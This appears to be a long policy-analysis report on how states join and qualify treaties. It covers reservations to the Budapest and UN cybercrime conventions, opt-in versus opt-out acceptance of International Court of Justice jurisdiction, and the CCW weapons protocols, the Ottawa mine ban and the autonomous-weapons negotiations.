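Kazakhstan acceded to the convention on 14 October 2026, a month after Seychelles, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Neither state made a reservation. Kazakhstan's accession brings the number of states that have ratified or acceded to 84, although the convention does not enter into force for Seychelles until January 2027 and for Kazakhstan until February 2027. Ireland and South Africa signed more than twenty years ago but have not ratified.

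| Joined | Parties | Made reservations on joining | No reservations now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2009 | 26 | 13 (50%) | 14 |
| 2010–2019 | 38 | 21 (55%) | 18 |
| 2020–October 2026 | 20 | 4 (20%) | 16 |
| **Total** | **84** | **38 (45%)** | **48** |

At the end of 2009, half the parties had no reservations. The share was the same ten years later and has since risen to 57 per cent. New parties account for all of that rise, because no party has dropped its last reservation since 2019. Among the 26 earliest parties, the share has risen only from 50 to 54 per cent, because Iceland dropped its last reservation. This is close to the hypothetical history in which uptake rises while the original holdouts keep their reservations.

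The way countries join may partly explain this. A state outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the negotiations needs an invitation, and every existing party must agree to it. The process starts once the state has at least a draft law to implement the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols*. A country that uses the convention to write its first cybercrime law has less to reserve than one with an old and detailed criminal code. Some of the newer parties may also have examined the text less closely. The courts and police of a country that made no reservations may still fall short of the convention's requirements.

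Of the recent parties, only Colombia, Sweden, Nigeria and New Zealand made reservations. New Zealand, which joined in August 2025, will not provide warrants for intercepting traffic data where the maximum sentence is below seven years. Australia had set its threshold at three years in 2012. New Zealand also declined to extend its jurisdiction to crimes that its citizens commit wholly abroad. Nigeria's reservations show how exceptions can spread. Its text on preserving data matches the United Kingdom's from 2011 almost word for word, and its federal clause matches that of the United States.

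### New obligations through two protocols

The convention is very hard to amend because all 84 parties must accept an amendment before it takes effect. The Council of Europe has instead added obligations through two optional protocols. The first, from 2003, deals with racist and xenophobic acts committed through computer systems. Countries can narrow what they accept under this protocol too. Montenegro, for example, punishes denial of genocide only when the speaker intends to incite hatred, discrimination or violence.

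The second protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, is meant to speed up getting evidence from abroad. Article 7, its main innovation, lets investigators in one country send an order directly to a service provider in another to find out who holds an account. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* also describes direct requests to companies that register domain names, faster exchanges between governments, emergency assistance, joint investigations and testimony by video.

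The second protocol also limits which reservations a party can make. The most important reservation lets a party refuse Article 7 altogether. The European Commission proposed that EU members not use this reservation, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)719* (2021).

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* lists 52 signatories and four ratifications more than four years after the protocol opened for signature. The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force.

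| Party | Ratified | Position on Article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | February 2023 | Accepted, with no conditions |
| Japan | August 2023 | Refused |
| Hungary | February 2026 | Accepted, if a prosecutor or similar authority supervises the order and Hungary is notified |
| Costa Rica | April 2026 | Accepted, on similar conditions |

About 62 per cent of the convention's parties have signed the protocol and 5 per cent have ratified it. The signatures show that governments wanted to be associated with it, but are weak evidence that it will bind many countries soon. The EU authorised its members to ratify in February 2023, but only Hungary has done so.

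### Changes in national law and in actual cooperation

The convention has influenced laws well beyond its membership. *DoS Criminalization*, a study of how it affected national laws on denial-of-service attacks, names Egypt, India, Indonesia and Pakistan alongside parties as countries whose cybercrime laws are in line with it. None of the four has joined. A count of parties therefore understates the convention's reach. The effect of joining is also harder to isolate, because some countries would have copied the text without joining.

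Researchers tried to measure the convention's effect on crime in a study summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017). They examined distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a target with traffic until it stops working, across 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. They counted 23 of the countries as members, 12 of them with reservations, which matches the ratifications on file at the end of 2008.

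"Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation: Evidence from Distributed Denial of Service Attacks" estimates that enforcing the convention reduced such attacks by at least 11.8 per cent, but finds no similar deterrent effect where the enforcing country had made a reservation on international cooperation. If that holds, a single exception can remove much of a treaty's practical value, and counting parties without looking at their reservations would be seriously misleading.

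But the second finding may rest on very few countries, because only four of the 12 reserving members (Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Slovakia) had by then made the reservation on preserving data for other countries. The researchers also found signs of displacement, with some attackers switching to targets elsewhere, so the fall in attacks on members overstates the fall worldwide. The data are almost twenty years old and cover only one type of attack.

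Evidence on everyday cooperation is thinner. The Council of Europe says the convention has built relationships among hundreds of practitioners, and that these help in emergencies even when nobody invokes a specific article. That is plausible, and governments do keep the contact network up to date, as many recent entries in the depositary record are new contact details. But when the Council presented the second protocol, it also acknowledged that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a prosecution or a court decision. The original convention has not solved the problem of getting evidence across borders.

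### Rights and safeguards

Article 14 requires parties to apply most of the convention's investigative powers to any offence for which the evidence is electronic, not only to the crimes the convention lists. Today that can mean almost any offence. Critics worry that this gives governments an international justification for surveillance while leaving the protection of those affected mostly to national law.

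Defenders can point to Article 15, which requires adequate protection of human rights, respect for proportionality and, where appropriate, supervision by a judge or another independent body. Parties cannot make reservations to it, because it is not on the list in Article 42. This safeguards people in countries under the European Court of Human Rights. It protects people less elsewhere, because Article 15 refers to the human rights obligations each party has already undertaken, and these vary. It offers little protection in a country with weak courts and few such obligations.

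Some of the reservations are safeguards. Sixteen parties have used Article 14 to limit surveillance, in most cases by allowing the collection of traffic data only for more serious crimes. Norway said it restricts "privacy-invasive coercive measures" mainly to offences that carry at least five years in prison. No party has withdrawn such a reservation. These parties count as holdouts in the tally of upgrades, but keeping the reservation is not necessarily a failure, because withdrawing it would allow their police to monitor more people for lesser offences.

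### The UN convention and its early reservations

A second global treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, now covers much of the same subject matter. Russia initiated it, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Many of its offences come from the Budapest Convention, and it adds online fraud, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Governments began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. By late September 2026 it had 95 signatories, including the EU, and three ratifications (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

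The UN convention has no closed list of reservations. Several articles expressly allow reservations, and others are open to any reservation compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2025). The Commission maintains that the human rights safeguards are part of that object and purpose, so parties cannot make reservations to them. It calls the safeguards unprecedented for a treaty of this kind, because a party may refuse to cooperate if it believes a request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. But the bar on reservations to the safeguards is a matter of interpretation, and another government could read the text differently.

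Critics doubt that the safeguards will work in practice. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on how far outside organisations may take part in meetings of the parties. Some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, which would make abuses harder to raise. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, regards it as another opening for Russia to promote state control of information. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026) reports that Russia plans to ratify with reservations because it does not agree with everything in the final text.

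All three countries that have ratified so far made reservations. Azerbaijan, which is also a party to the Budapest Convention, repeated the substance of its Budapest reservations on damage to data and hacking tools. It also narrowed the offence of illegal access, which it had accepted there without conditions. Qatar rejected three articles, on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, because it considers them contrary to Islamic law, its legislation and its social values. The Budapest Convention would have let it decline parts of the offence on child abuse images but not all of it. Vietnam accepted all the offences but declared that it would apply the convention through its own law and on the basis of reciprocity. All three also refused the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice.

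## Accepting the World Court: the same obligation as opt-in and opt-out

When Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam ratified the UN cybercrime convention, they all rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Treaties on subjects from torture to mercury pollution contain a similar clause with much the same obligation, but the way countries accept or refuse it varies. Some treaties let countries opt out, others let them opt in, and a few put the Court's role in a separate protocol.

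Accepting the World Court's jurisdiction is nearly the same obligation whether it is opt-in or opt-out, so comparing uptake under the two forms can show how much the form matters. The technology treaties don't allow that comparison. The AI convention and the Budapest Convention differ in both the kind of choice they offer and the obligations it covers, so either difference could explain a gap in uptake.

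### How a country consents to be sued

The International Court of Justice, or World Court, is the UN's main judicial body. It decides legal disputes between states and its judgments bind them, but it can hear a case only if both sides have consented. Two governments can agree to submit an existing dispute. A government can also consent in advance, and then it can't refuse when another country sues. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019), a University of Oxford study, counted 150 contentious cases between 1946 and December 2019. In 111 of them, one state sued another on the basis of advance consent.

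Much of states' consent to the World Court's jurisdiction comes from clauses in treaties on other subjects, which cover only disputes about the treaty in question. The Convention against Torture has an opt-out clause, and a party that didn't use it on joining can't do so later. The 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury has an opt-in clause, and the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations puts its clause in an optional protocol.

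In each case the choice is reciprocal, so a country that has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction under a treaty can't use that treaty to sue one that has.

### Five per cent and eighty per cent

Galbraith's *Treaty Options* (2013) used this variation to challenge a common assumption in treaty research, that governments weigh an obligation's costs and benefits and pay little attention to how it is presented. It treated reservations, opt-in and opt-out clauses, and optional protocols as forms of "treaty option" that let a state vary its commitment. If the assumption were right, states would accept the Court's jurisdiction at similar rates whether they had to file a declaration to opt in or a reservation to opt out.

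Galbraith found that when major multilateral treaties let parties opt out of the World Court's jurisdiction, about 20 per cent do so on average. When the treaty has an opt-in clause instead, about 5 per cent opt in. States join optional protocols more often than they use opt-in clauses. The protocol on diplomatic relations, for example, had 70 parties, according to Vermeer and Akande.

| Form | If a party does nothing | Parties that accept the Court |
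|---|---|---|
| Opt-out clause | It has accepted | About 80% on average |
| Optional protocol on diplomatic relations | It has not accepted | 70 states, or more than a third of the convention's parties |
| Opt-in clause inside the treaty | It has not accepted | About 5% on average |

The practical gap is wider than the gap between these percentages, because the Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. A treaty with 100 parties has 4,950 possible pairs of opponents. If 80 parties accept, the Court can hear disputes between 3,160 of those pairs, or 64 per cent. If 5 accept, the number falls to 10 pairs, or 0.2 per cent. No case has reached the Court through an opt-in clause inside a treaty, according to Vermeer and Akande, whereas applicants have invoked the optional protocols on diplomatic and consular relations nine times.

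Galbraith also looked at human rights treaties, several of which let individuals complain to a committee of experts. States accept this procedure through an opt-in declaration under the conventions on torture and racial discrimination, and by joining an optional protocol under the covenant on civil and political rights and the convention on discrimination against women. *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, Hyvarinen's summary of Galbraith's article for climate negotiators, reports that states mostly join the optional protocols at much higher rates than they make the declarations.

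### Clauses that became easier to escape

Negotiators have nevertheless moved towards the form with the lowest uptake. Vermeer and Akande examined 239 multilateral treaties concluded since 1945 and deposited with the UN Secretary-General. They counted those that let one party take another to the Court without the other's consent to the particular case, including treaties that allow this only if parties have opted in.

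| Period | Treaties | With a clause on the Court | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1969 | 72 | 35 (49%) | At first no stated way out, later opt-out |
| 1970–1989 | 66 | 14 (21%) | Mostly opt-out or opt-in |
| 1990–2009 | 85 | 35 (41%) | Opt-in on the environment, opt-out on crime |
| 2010–2019 | 16 | 5 (31%) | Opt-in only |

The drop in the 1970s probably reflects anger at the Court. In 1966 the Court had dismissed a case against South Africa over its rule in South West Africa (now Namibia), and many newly independent states concluded that the Court served Western interests. Its reputation later improved, and clauses on the Court became common again. But much of the recovery in the 1990s came from opt-in clauses, mostly in environmental treaties, and these clauses gave the Court hardly any new jurisdiction. The last treaty in the sample to forbid reservations to a clause on the Court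 dates from 1961.

A 1998 protocol on air pollution by heavy metals shows how little an opt-in clause can add. Of its 34 parties, Austria, Liechtenstein and the Netherlands accepted both the Court and arbitration, and Norway accepted only the Court. These four countries make up 12 per cent of the parties, which is above Galbraith's average, though Vermeer and Akande call it typical. All four had also accepted the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general. The clause therefore brought in no new countries, and for these four it could only add disputes that their general acceptances excluded.

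Vermeer and Akande found that none of the disarmament treaties in their sample provides for compulsory jurisdiction, even as an opt-in. Some mention the Court as one of several options if both sides agree, and two let treaty bodies ask it for an advisory opinion with the UN General Assembly's authorisation. The treaties often rely on reports and inspections to check compliance. Vermeer and Akande think this is because disarmament is so closely tied to national security.

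The sample includes twelve treaties against crime from 1989 to 2005, and ten of them have an opt-out clause. Disputes under these clauses can usually go to the Court only after negotiation and an attempt at arbitration. The treaties mostly target terrorists, traffickers and other private actors, so governments may see less risk of ending up in court themselves.

### The Court's own opt-in

Under Article 36(2) of the Court's statute, known as the Optional Clause, a state may also declare that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction in all legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. All 193 UN members can do this because they are parties to the statute. Like Article 3 of the AI convention, the clause was a compromise between many small and middle powers, which wanted compulsory jurisdiction for every state, and the leading powers, which wanted to choose whether to accept it.

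| Date | Declarations | Eligible states | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 (the Court's predecessor) | 42 | 49 | 86% |
| 1955 | 33 | 80 | 41% |
| 1979 | 45 | 155 | 29% |
| 1993 | 56 | 186 | 30% |
| 2009 | 67 | 192 | 35% |
| 2019 | 74 | 193 | 38% |
| February 2026 | 75 | 193 | 39% |

The last row comes from the American Society of International Law's *International Law in Brief* (2026), which reports that Iceland filed a declaration on 26 February 2026, bringing the total to 75. The other figures come from Vermeer and Akande. The 1934 figure overstates how widely countries accepted the older court, because the United States and several other countries had never joined its statute and so do not count as eligible.

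Between 1955 and 1979, the share of UN members accepting the Court's jurisdiction fell even though the number of declarations rose, because most newly independent countries that joined the UN did not accept it. Growth since then has come largely from long-standing members. Vermeer and Akande list 26 states that accepted the present Court's general jurisdiction for the first time between 1990 and 2019, and 19 of them had belonged to the UN since before 1990. Italy, a member since 1955, accepted in 2014, and Iceland accepted 79 years after joining. The Budapest Convention has seldom produced such upgrades by existing parties, but those at the Court have come slowly, with a net gain of one state from late 2019 to early 2026.

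A state that files a declaration also gains the right to sue every other state that has one, and some governments have filed for that purpose. Cameroon made its declaration in 1994 and sued Nigeria the same year. Most states that filed in order to sue kept their declarations afterwards. Governments also seem to be influenced by their neighbours. Several post-Communist countries followed Poland, which accepted in 1990, and by 2019, 24 of the EU's 28 members had accepted, but only 8 of the 55 states in the UN's Asia-Pacific group had. Official pressure on the rest is mild. In *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court*, a British statement to the General Assembly, Langrish pointed to the UK's own acceptance and repeated the Assembly's call for other states to accept.

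Only three states left the system between 1990 and 2019 (Nauru, Colombia and Serbia), so acceptance has looked fairly durable in recent decades. The earlier departures involved more powerful countries. France ended its acceptance in 1974, after the Court issued interim orders on French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States left after the Court ruled in 1984 that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for armed rebels. Washington had tried to exclude the case three days before Nicaragua filed it, but its own declaration required six months' notice. It announced its exit on 7 October 1985, ending forty years of acceptance. According to *Reaccepting the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, which urged Washington to file a new declaration, the State Department complained that existing US reservations gave too little protection. Israel left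 the same year. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom still has a declaration.

The count of declarations also misses smaller downgrades. Australia replaced its declaration in 2002, partly to prevent a lawsuit by Timor-Leste over their maritime boundary. The United Kingdom widened an exclusion for Commonwealth countries to cover former members, so that Mauritius could not leave the Commonwealth to sue over the Chagos Islands. Pakistan added reservations in 2017, and India did so in 2019. More than half of the declarations in force in 2019 allowed the government to end them without notice, including 21 of the 25 made since 2000. Some declarations cover very little to begin with. Egypt's counts the same as Sweden's but applies only to disputes about an 1888 convention on the Suez Canal.

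### Defaults, framing or prior resistance

Galbraith explains the gap between 5 and 80 per cent with two effects from behavioural economics. People tend to stay with whatever applies if they do nothing (a default effect), and they respond to how a choice is presented even when its content is the same (a framing effect). On this account, many governments have no strong view about the Court, so they accept its jurisdiction when acceptance is the default and ignore it when accepting takes an extra step.

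If the opt-in and opt-out treaties were otherwise alike, the averages would mean that about 5 per cent of parties accept under either form, about 20 per cent refuse under either, and the remaining 75 per cent go along with the default. The 75 per cent figure is almost certainly too high, because the treaties differ in other ways.

Negotiators may choose an opt-in clause because many governments already object to the obligation. Environmental treaties fit this explanation well. Pollution often harms many countries at once, and a lawsuit between two of them is poorly suited to addressing it. Governments may also doubt that judges can weigh complex scientific evidence, or fear expensive rulings. Most environmental treaties have their own systems for reviewing compliance, which states seem to prefer. On this view, few countries would have accepted the Court under any wording.

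The Oxford sample can't separate the effect of a clause's form from the effect of the treaty's subject, because the two overlap almost completely. Since 1985 no environmental treaty in the sample has gone beyond an opt-in clause, and the crime treaties with a clause on the Court all use opt-outs. A researcher would need environmental treaties with opt-outs, or crime treaties with opt-ins, to tell the two effects apart.

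Other evidence suggests that resistance only partly explains the low uptake. Under the UN climate convention, only the Netherlands had opted in when Hyvarinen wrote, although dozens of the convention's parties had already accepted the Court for legal disputes in general. Those governments can't all have been deeply opposed to being sued. They may have seen little point in accepting twice, which would be a sensible reason for inaction rather than a bias. The Optional Clause exposes a state to far more lawsuits than a clause in a single treaty, yet its uptake is several times higher. It also gives the state a much broader right to sue, so this comparison is also imperfect.

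Participation in optional protocols is harder to explain by resistance or defaults. More states join protocols than accept opt-in clauses, even though a state that does nothing is outside both. Framing could explain the difference, because a protocol is a separate treaty that states sign and ratify, so ministers are more likely to consider it than a declaration mentioned in one paragraph of a long text. But the best-known protocols on the Court date from around 1960 and concern diplomats and consuls, whom nearly every government wants to protect. The human rights comparison is more persuasive because it stays within one field, though even there the underlying treaties differ.

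It is also unclear whether findings on individuals apply to governments. Van Aaken (2014), in *Behavioral International Law and Economics*, notes that economists had simply assumed that biases cancel out in large organisations or do not occur there. She thinks behavioural research can help explain treaty design, but sees applying it to states rather than individuals as a real methodological problem. Broude discusses the same objection in *Behavioral International Law*. But a default could matter even without psychological bias, because foreign ministries have limited time and someone must draft a declaration, consult other departments and perhaps ask parliament. Making a reservation also takes work, and it means refusing publicly.

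The default has little effect on governments that have already decided to reject the Court's jurisdiction. China opts out in nearly every treaty that allows it, and the United States has done so almost without exception since the Nicaragua case. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and more than a dozen other countries do the same. Changing the default from opt-in to opt-out would probably add many parties to an obligation, but it could still miss some of the most powerful countries.

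As Hyvarinen summarises it, Galbraith advises negotiators who want a strong treaty to avoid opt-in clauses, use opt-outs or ordinary reservations, and fall back on optional protocols if they must. Hyvarinen addressed this advice to climate negotiators, but they didn't follow it on the Court, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 has an opt-in clause.

### A promise about lawsuits and a rule of conduct

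Accepting the Court's jurisdiction adds no rules about how a government must behave, and it places no burden on the government until another country sues. In 2006 the Court held that Rwanda could reject jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention because doing so left Rwanda's duties on genocide unchanged. In 1989 the Soviet Union withdrew its reservations to the Court's jurisdiction under six human rights conventions. Russia was not sued under any of them until 2008, when Georgia brought a case under one. Ukraine did the same in 2017.

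States that readily accepted the Court's jurisdiction may withdraw once they are sued or lose a case. The United States withdrew from the optional protocol on consular relations after losing cases about foreigners on death row, and from the one on diplomatic relations in 2018, after Palestine sued over the American embassy's move to Jerusalem. Colombia left a regional treaty on settling disputes in 2012, after the Court ruled against it in a case brought by Nicaragua. Vermeer and Akande point out that a country could leave any of these agreements without giving up a major multilateral treaty on another subject. So although a separate protocol seems to attract more members than an opt-in clause, it is also easier to leave than a clause in the main text.

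A rule requiring companies to test their AI systems or disclose information about them would impose burdens from the first day. Governments would need laws and regulators, and the companies would lobby before ratification. More governments would probably have a firm view in advance, so a default would sway fewer of them, and the gap of 75 percentage points is a poor forecast for such a rule. The opt-out half of the finding may apply better to it. Parties to the Budapest Convention, which does regulate conduct, have used only about one in eight of the reservations open to them.

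## The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its menu of protocols

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) regulates how armies fight and lets each country choose which weapons it accepts rules on. States adopted it in Geneva in October 1980, and it now has 128 parties. Countries have had more than forty years to accept more of its rules, about twice as long as under the Budapest Convention.

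### Separate protocols for separate weapons

The main treaty covers how to join, leave and add protocols, and the protocols contain almost all the bans and restrictions on weapons. A country must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can accept others at any later time by notifying the UN Secretary-General. A country must give a year's notice to leave, and if it is at war when the year ends, it must keep to the rules until the fighting stops.

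The minimum of two protocols was easy to meet. Protocol I prohibits weapons designed to injure with fragments that X-rays can't detect, such as splinters of glass or plastic. No army relied on such weapons, so a country could accept this protocol without giving up anything important, and needed only one more.

The table combines July 2023 figures from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, with figures from a draft the UN prepared for a conference in November 2006.

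| Protocol | Adopted | What it restricts | Parties, 2006 | Parties, 2023 | Share of the 126 parties in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Fragments that X-rays can't detect | 98 | 119 | 94% |
| II | 1980 | Mines and booby traps | 87 | A limited number | – |
| II, amended | 1996 | The same, with stricter rules | 86 | 106 | 84% |
| III | 1980 | Incendiary weapons | 93 | 115 | 91% |
| IV | 1995 | Lasers designed to blind | 82 | 109 | 87% |
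| V | 2003 | Unexploded and abandoned munitions | 23 | 97 | 77% |

More countries have accepted the protocol that costs nothing than any other, and the fewest have accepted Protocol V, which is the newest and can require expensive clearance work. But Protocol V has also gained parties fastest. The convention had about 100 parties in 2006 and gained about 26 by 2023, so most of the 74 countries that accepted Protocol V in those years must have been existing members upgrading their commitments.

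The United States took fourteen years to accept all of the convention's protocols. It ratified the convention in 1995 with Protocols I and II, accepted the stricter mine rules in 1999, and added Protocols III, IV and V in January 2009. Its reservation to Protocol III allows it to use incendiary weapons against military targets among civilians if it judges that they would do less harm than the alternatives. Other countries have accepted only some of the protocols. Israel, for example, has been a party since 1995 but has never accepted Protocols III or V.

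### Extending the rules to civil wars

The convention originally applied to wars between states and to some wars of national liberation. Most wars since 1980 have been civil wars. In December 2001 the parties amended Article 1 to cover these too, but the amendment applies only to countries that accept it.

The amendment is the closest the weapons treaties come to the choice in Article 3 of the AI convention, because the rules stay the same and each party decides how widely they apply. A government that accepts the amendment must follow the protocols it has joined when it fights rebels on its own territory, and the rebels must follow them too. Riots and isolated violence remain outside the treaty. Later protocols may set a different scope.

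The United Nations' *Amendement à l'article premier de la Convention sur l'interdiction ou la limitation* lists 90 acceptances with their dates.

| By the end of | Countries that had accepted | Large states added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 21 | Canada, China, France, Japan, United Kingdom |
| 2006 | 49 | Germany, India, Italy |
| 2009 | 73 | Russia, United States |
| 2017 | 86 | Bangladesh, Brazil, South Africa |
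| 2024 | 90 | Philippines |

About 70 per cent of the convention's parties have accepted the amendment to Article I. Israel, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia are the most prominent parties that have not. No country has renounced its acceptance, according to the Dutch government's record, Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*.

Most acceptances of the amendment came from countries that were already parties to the convention in December 2001. Comparing acceptances with joining dates shows that about 67 of the 88 parties at that time (76 per cent) later accepted it, as did about 23 of the 40 countries that have joined since (58 per cent). Under the Vienna Convention's general rule, some of the other 17 newcomers may also be bound by the amended text, but the UN's list counts only express acceptances. In the Budapest Convention, by contrast, most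 of the change came from newcomers.

Many of these states gave up little by accepting the amendment. The 1996 mine protocol already covered civil wars, so its parties had accepted such limits for the weapon that mattered most. In 1995 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had also held that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, restricts the weapons they may use in civil wars. A government that accepted the amendment was often confirming a duty it already recognised, and it gained a legal standard to hold rebels to.

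Countries that were parties in 2001 have nearly stopped accepting the amendment, with only six doing so since the end of 2009. Among parties with recent civil wars, Colombia, Iraq and Sri Lanka have accepted it, but Mali and Uganda have not. Ethiopia, Myanmar, Sudan, Syria and Yemen never joined the convention, so the amendment doesn't cover some of the worst civil wars of this century.

### From weak landmine rules to a ban

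The original Protocol II banned indiscriminate use of landmines and required armies to record the location of minefields they had planned in advance and to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. It did not prohibit any type of landmine. Like the rest of the convention at the time, it also did not apply to civil wars, even though armies and rebels were laying millions of mines in such wars in Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia and elsewhere.

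In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, soon also called for a ban. France asked for a conference to review the protocol. The conference opened in Vienna in September 1995, but that session ended without agreement on mines, and the negotiators needed two more sessions in Geneva to finish.

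The amended Protocol II of May 1996 was much more detailed. It covered civil wars, banned antipersonnel mines that metal detectors can't find, and required other antipersonnel mines to destroy themselves unless they lay in marked and guarded areas. At most one in ten could fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand could still work after 120 days. Countries could delay complying with the main technical requirements for up to nine years. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all accepted the protocol within a decade.

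The conference decided by consensus, so any government could block a proposal. States that wanted a total ban concluded that they would never get one there. Canada invited them to Ottawa in October 1996, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. Austria wrote the draft. The final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, although the delegates adopted the text without a vote. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes, and withdrew from the talks when the others refused.

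The Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear mined land. They may not make reservations. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it, and by mid-2025 it had 166 parties. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have never joined.

Countries that wanted stricter landmine rules than the CCW offered could join the Ottawa Mine Ban Convention without persuading the holdouts or leaving the CCW, and many belong to both treaties. A count of upgrades within the CCW would miss the most important change its members made on landmines, because they made it under the Ottawa Convention.

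### Cluster munitions and the weaker protocol that failed

Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bomblets, many of which fail to explode and can kill civilians later. After a CCW conference in November 2006 declined to start negotiations on a ban, Norway announced a separate process to negotiate one. More than a hundred countries adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and it entered into force in 2010.

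CCW members then tried to agree on a weaker protocol. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let countries keep using many others for a transition period. The United States and other supporters argued that it would cover the countries that held most of the world's stocks and had stayed out of the ban. In November 2011, about 50 governments objected that the draft would give new legal cover to weapons that the ban prohibited. It failed for lack of consensus, under the same rule that had protected the states most reluctant to accept limits in the landmine talks.

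Both sides had a case, because the protocol would probably have removed some old and unreliable weapons from large arsenals but might also have weakened the stigma that discourages countries outside the ban from using the rest.

### Withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention

No country had left the Ottawa Convention before 2025. Then five countries on NATO's eastern flank did so within a few months of each other, citing the threat from Russia.

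| Country | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Finland | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Poland | August 2025 | February 2026 |

The withdrawals reduced the number of parties from 166 to 161. Ukraine couldn't leave during the war because the treaty binds a withdrawing country until any conflict it is fighting has ended. Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text doesn't provide for suspension. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions ban in March 2025.

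These departures support a common criticism of strict treaties. Because the Ottawa Convention allows no reservations, a government that wants mines for a single border has to leave the treaty entirely. An optional clause might have kept Finland in, still bound not to export mines or use them elsewhere. The countries that left made up only 3 per cent of the membership, but they had the greatest military reason to want mines, which makes their loss more serious. Officials in Finland and Lithuania have announced plans to produce mines again.

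Members of the looser treaty have stayed, including the major military powers, but they have had little reason to leave because the amended Protocol II lets them keep and use most of the mines they want. Membership has not guaranteed compliance. Russia is a party to the protocol and has laid antipersonnel mines across large areas of Ukraine since 2022, and there have been many reports of mines that break the protocol's rules.

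The stricter Mine Ban Treaty still has the better record on most measures. Even after the withdrawals, it has about 55 more parties than the CCW's amended mines protocol had in 2023. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, which the CCW never required. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. An exception for threatened borders might have kept the five countries that withdrew, but it would have been available to all the other members from the start, and some of them would probably have kept mines that they instead destroyed.

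Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland remain parties to the amended Protocol II, so they must still mark or guard minefields, use detectable mines and protect civilians. A country that leaves a strict treaty is still bound by looser rules if it accepted those as well.

### A ban on lasers that blind

The 1995 Vienna conference failed to agree on landmines but adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits using laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness or transferring them to anyone. According to UNODA, these weapons were banned before anyone had used them. The protocol entered into force in July 1998 and had 111 parties by May 2026, or 87 per cent of the convention's members.

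Governments arguably gave up very little by agreeing to the protocol on blinding lasers. Few armies had plans for these weapons, and none depended on them. The protocol still allows the lasers that armies wanted for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. It also does not forbid countries to develop or produce the banned weapons.

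Governments did give something up. A Chinese company was marketing a portable laser that could damage eyes at long range, and the US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted system, which the Pentagon cancelled shortly before states adopted the protocol. Cheap, portable lasers might have spread quickly once one army used them. There has been no known large-scale use of such lasers in three decades, but nobody can show that the protocol prevented it, since armies might have lost interest anyway.

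The comparison with landmines is useful because the same governments negotiated both issues at the same conference, under the same consensus rule. They could agree to ban blinding lasers before armies had bought them and built tactics around them. Armies already had large stocks of landmines, and generals considered them essential. Acting early helped, but so did the lasers' low military value, and one case can't separate the two effects.

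### Autonomous weapons and the review conference of November 2026

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, are now the main test of whether the CCW can add another protocol. Governments have discussed them in a formal expert group since 2017. In 2018 and 2019, the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which reaffirm that the existing laws of war apply to them.

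In 2023 the parties asked the group to draw up "elements" of a possible agreement, and the group adopted them on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents, describes them. Human commanders should remain responsible for the weapons and limit the types of target and the duration and area of an attack. Where feasible, they should be able to stop or disable a weapon. Governments should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust a machine's judgment too readily. The definition excludes weapons for which a person chooses the specific target and the timing of the attack.

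The elements contain no specific bans. The ICRC had asked for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users can't predict. In its working paper for the conference, the ICRC noted that the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text.

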